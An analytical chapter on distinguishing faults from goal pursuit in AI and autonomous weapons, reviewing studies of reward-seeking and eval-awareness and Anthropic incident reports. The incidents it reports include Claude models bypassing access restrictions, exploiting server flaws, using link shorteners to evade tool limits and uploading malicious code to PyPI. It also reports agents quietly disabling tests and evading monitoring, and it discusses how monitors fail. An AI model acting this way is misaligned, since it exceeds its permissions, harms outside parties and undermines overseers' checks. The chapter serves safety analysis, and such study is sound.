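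Current risk categories now also recognise harm from weapons that work as intended, but this does not give anyone the authority to slow down both sides of a military competition. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because an AI company can do little about them alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had drawn the same conclusion about international competition. They quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

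Current categories repeat other weaknesses of the earlier debate in new terms. Lin and colleagues included programming errors in a category they named "Robots running amok". Shah and colleagues describe the main driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", but the category includes biased loan software, which is not an adversary. The international report uses "malfunction" broadly, much as the directive defines failure, but it treats deliberate attacks separately and warns that they are especially difficult to defend against. It also lists the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence on loss of control.

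Shah and colleagues argue that defences built to withstand an adversary should usually be enough to prevent severe harm from mistakes too. That is true of a cap on ammunition but not of encryption. They concede that severe mistakes are more plausible in military applications, where competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks. Their remedies include careful deployment in stages, which Lin and colleagues had recommended for robots, and a "shield" that checks each action before the AI carries it out. The shield is much like Arkin's governor and has the same weakness if it relies on the drone's own information about the target.

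Measuring harm against the developer's intent also fails to cover misuse by the people in charge. The directive's phrase "unauthorized parties" leaves much the same gap, because those people are authorised. Lin and colleagues had at least given the rogue officer a separate heading in 2008.

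## Telling a fault from a pursued goal in current AI systems

To tell whether a failure was a mistake or misalignment, investigators need evidence of why it happened, and the damage alone seldom provides any. If a drone burns three trucks, the wreckage looks the same whether snow confused the drone's camera or its software was planning around recall orders. Better evidence has become available since large language models began to work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and using websites. An agent leaves a log of its steps, and researchers can restart it from a point in that log, change one thing and see whether it acts differently.

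### Three tests

If the army still has a working copy of the drone's software, it could test the software with different trucks, in a desert or a city, and without snow. If the drone attacks because it misreads snow, the attacks will stop when there is no snow. If it is pursuing points, it should keep avoiding recalls by whatever means each setting offers. But a fault can also recur reliably, like the one that disabled eight F-22s when they crossed the International Date Line, so the testers have to vary everything except the suspected goal.

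The army could also put an obstacle in the drone's way, such as a second relay to carry orders. A faulty drone would keep burning the same trucks, while one pursuing a goal might destroy both relays or fly behind a hill where no order could reach it. Random retries sometimes get past an obstacle too, so a detour is good evidence of a goal only if it suits the particular obstacle. An enemy controlling the drone would also adapt, so the army has to rule out capture first.

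The remaining test is to change only what the system has learned about its score and see whether its behavior changes. A change suggests that the system was pursuing the score, since a fault such as a camera confused by snow would occur whatever the score was. The test requires software that can represent its score, which a language model can do and a simple flight controller can't.

All three methods test whether a system is pursuing a goal. That is not enough to prove betrayal, because a drone with a badly chosen goal may still land when told to.

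Tests can also mislead if a system behaves differently in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. A poor result may therefore reflect an agent's wrong guess about the purpose of the test.

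Anthropic's reviews found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for saying little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

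A machine that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent way, while a merely unreliable one should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. At 0 every error is the same, and at 1 the errors have no consistent direction.

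Take two drones that each drop four bombs at a target, and measure only how far east of it the bombs land. (The numbers are invented, and the study used other measures of error suited to its tasks.)

| | Metres east of the target | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drone | 2, 2, 10, 10 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 31% |
| Newer drone | −1, −1, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

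The newer drone has less bias and less scatter, but variance makes up a much larger share of its error because its bias has shrunk faster than its scatter. A rising variance share therefore does not mean that a system has become more erratic.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the variance share rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had a higher variance share, although their accuracy was about the same.

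As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, but that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to keep to it over many steps.

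When researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, its response differed in nearly every sample, which is hard to reconcile with a settled drive to stay switched on, like the one Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. But the model's answers are weaker evidence than its actions would be.

Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through erratic behaviour and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. There are several reasons to be cautious about this forecast.

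The share of error due to variance does not measure the amount of harm. Even if 80 per cent of a fleet's error is random, the consistent 20 per cent could still do most of the damage, because errors in the same direction add up while random ones partly cancel out.

The researchers also chose tasks with known right answers and believed that the training objectives for these tasks matched what the designers wanted. They worry that where the objective is wrong, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as models improve. This is Russell's King Midas problem, and a more capable drone would more reliably earn points for the wrong thing. The researchers therefore recommend more research on goal misspecification, though the phrase "industrial accidents" tends to obscure this conclusion.

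The result also depends on what the tester measures. Suppose a drone avoids recall three times, first by destroying the relay, then by flying behind a hill, and then by firing early. Its actions look scattered, but a tester who records only whether it obeyed will find the same failure each time.

Finally, the models date from 2025, and developers have greatly increased one kind of training since then.

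### What the grader wants

In that kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and an automated grader scores them, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A model that does what its developers want behaves exactly like one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them:

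1. Take one saved version of a model and make two copies.
2. Train the first copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Train the second on documents that reverse these preferences.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the instructions, but they expected a capable model to disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. Training on documents instead makes the claim part of what the model has learned. "Belief" here need only mean learned information that changes behaviour.

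The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish some coding work. The table shows how often each version broke the promise in roughly 300 attempts.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
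|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A later version of the model might simply respond more strongly to any document. To check this, the researchers used 14 coding tests and harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. The model's tendency to favour the grader's preference over a user's or developer's grew during training, while comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. The researchers also measured a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it that had already learned to cheat on tests for higher scores. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 in the one that cheated.

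The promise experiment shows why the variance share can mislead. Treat the late version's attempts as repeats of one task, with honesty as the right answer. When the grader rewards finishing:

bias² = 0.87² ≈ 0.76 and variance = 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 0.11, a variance share of 13%

When the grader rewards honesty:

bias² = 0.09² ≈ 0.01 and variance = 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08, a variance share of 91%

With one set of documents, the model seems to consistently pursue the wrong goal, while with the other it seems mostly honest, with a few random lapses. An inspector who saw only the copy with the second set might order more trials and then approve it.

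This is strong evidence that beliefs about reward can drive a model's behaviour and that training can strengthen the effect, but weaker evidence about the models companies release, which also receive safety training. The trend varied from test to test. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so a model that follows the grader in coding may not do so in conversation. The experiment also did not involve a model resisting shutdown. A model that seeks a grader's approval would presumably shut down if it expected approval for doing so. Højmark and colleagues are more worried about what such a model would do when no grader is watching.

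Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between the two studies. It describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a drive to perform well in training and tests. This description fits both sets of results, because a model can work erratically and still consistently favour actions that are likely to score well.

### Claude on real websites

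Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes four kinds of action by its Claude models, some of them on American government websites. The cases show how hard it is in practice to tell a fault from a pursued goal. Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal. It withheld many details to protect the sites, so any classification has to be tentative.

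| What Claude did | In favour of a fault | In favour of a pursued goal |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real site | The instructions may have been careless or unclear | It finished the task when it should have stopped |
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | It may have taken an open door for a permitted one | The flaw was a means to an end |
| Got past a restriction to data that required a token or a fee | It may have misread the restriction | It met a barrier and found another way |
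| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool | It may have taken the limit for a technical defect | The detour suited that particular limit |

The best-known case looks most like a malfunction. On 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields empty (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The model was following its instructions to make up tasks on live pages, and there was no block for it to work around. Using imitation websites instead would fix this.

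The workarounds, by contrast, pass the test of adapting to an obstacle. The tendency also recurs. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview, like Claude Opus 4.6 before it, sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to finishing a task. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of them. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

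Anthropic had investigated more serious incidents in greater depth a month earlier, and it changed its mind about them. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and left access open. In July Fortune (2026) wrote that the technology "had staged real-world autonomous hacks", while Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. The models had kept writing in their reasoning that everything was a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed this.

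In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had seen, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so of about 1 per cent. The investigators then reran the moment before it committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still took the harmful route in roughly 45 per cent of runs, the same as without the extra signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet kept it from uploading the program that way.

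Better information hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, so faulty information alone does not explain its actions. Anthropic also found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to escape oversight. It attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* still reported that the model had believed it was in a simulation, a claim Anthropic had just retracted.

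The October workarounds seem to be a milder case of the same thing, since Claude pursued its task past limits it should have respected. By the definitions used here, that is mostly malfunction, because the aim came from the operators and no report describes a model resisting a person who tried to stop it. The link shorteners come closest to betrayal, because a limit in the model's own tool is a small attempt to stop it. But these malfunctions adapt to obstacles, unlike faults such as a broken pin or a camera error caused by snow, so the usual remedies for faults are not enough.

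If a careless set-up caused the trouble, the remedy is to fix the set-up. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from the tests whatever the cause, but customers will still want agents that can use the web. If training has taught the models to finish tasks by any means, developers have to change the training, and Anthropic says it is removing training tasks that reward such behaviour. A third remedy, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, is a program outside the model that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

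Clearer instructions have a limited effect. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model immediately in 90 per cent of cases when it was the last item in the model's input, but in 40 per cent when three more steps of the model's own work followed it.

### From websites to weapons

Evidence from language models is nearly irrelevant to most weapons now in use. A Harpy has no representation of a grader, and an image classifier that mistakes a snowy truck for a tank is not pursuing a goal. Nor does the fact that o3 broke promises to a supervisor make it more likely that the drone in the 2023 story really killed its operator.

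The evidence matters more for a weapon that uses a language model to plan, or whose planning software learned by trial and error against a score. Such software could also learn to treat a restriction as just another obstacle. But nobody can use either rate to predict how many drone flights would end in wrong attacks, because the 87 per cent comes from one coding task given to a version of o3 without safety training, and the 2 per cent comes from software work.

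The tests carry over better than the numbers, though not completely. An army could put its planning software in a simulator, add a second relay and see how the software behaves. If the software cannot read, the army could not train it on invented documents and would have to train new copies with different scores instead. That would show what behavior the scoring rule produces, but not what goal the copy already flying is pursuing.

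An army would also usually have less evidence after an incident than Anthropic did. Anthropic had complete logs, the models' written reasoning and the ability to rerun any step, and its first diagnosis was still wrong. A drone that has exploded on its target may leave no log at all, and if an enemy was nearby, investigators would also have to consider capture.

Some of the findings are still useful for designing weapons. If an order to stop is only text that the planning software reads, the software may no longer follow it after a few more steps, so the cut-off should work independently of that software. A monitor likewise needs its own source of information about events. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.
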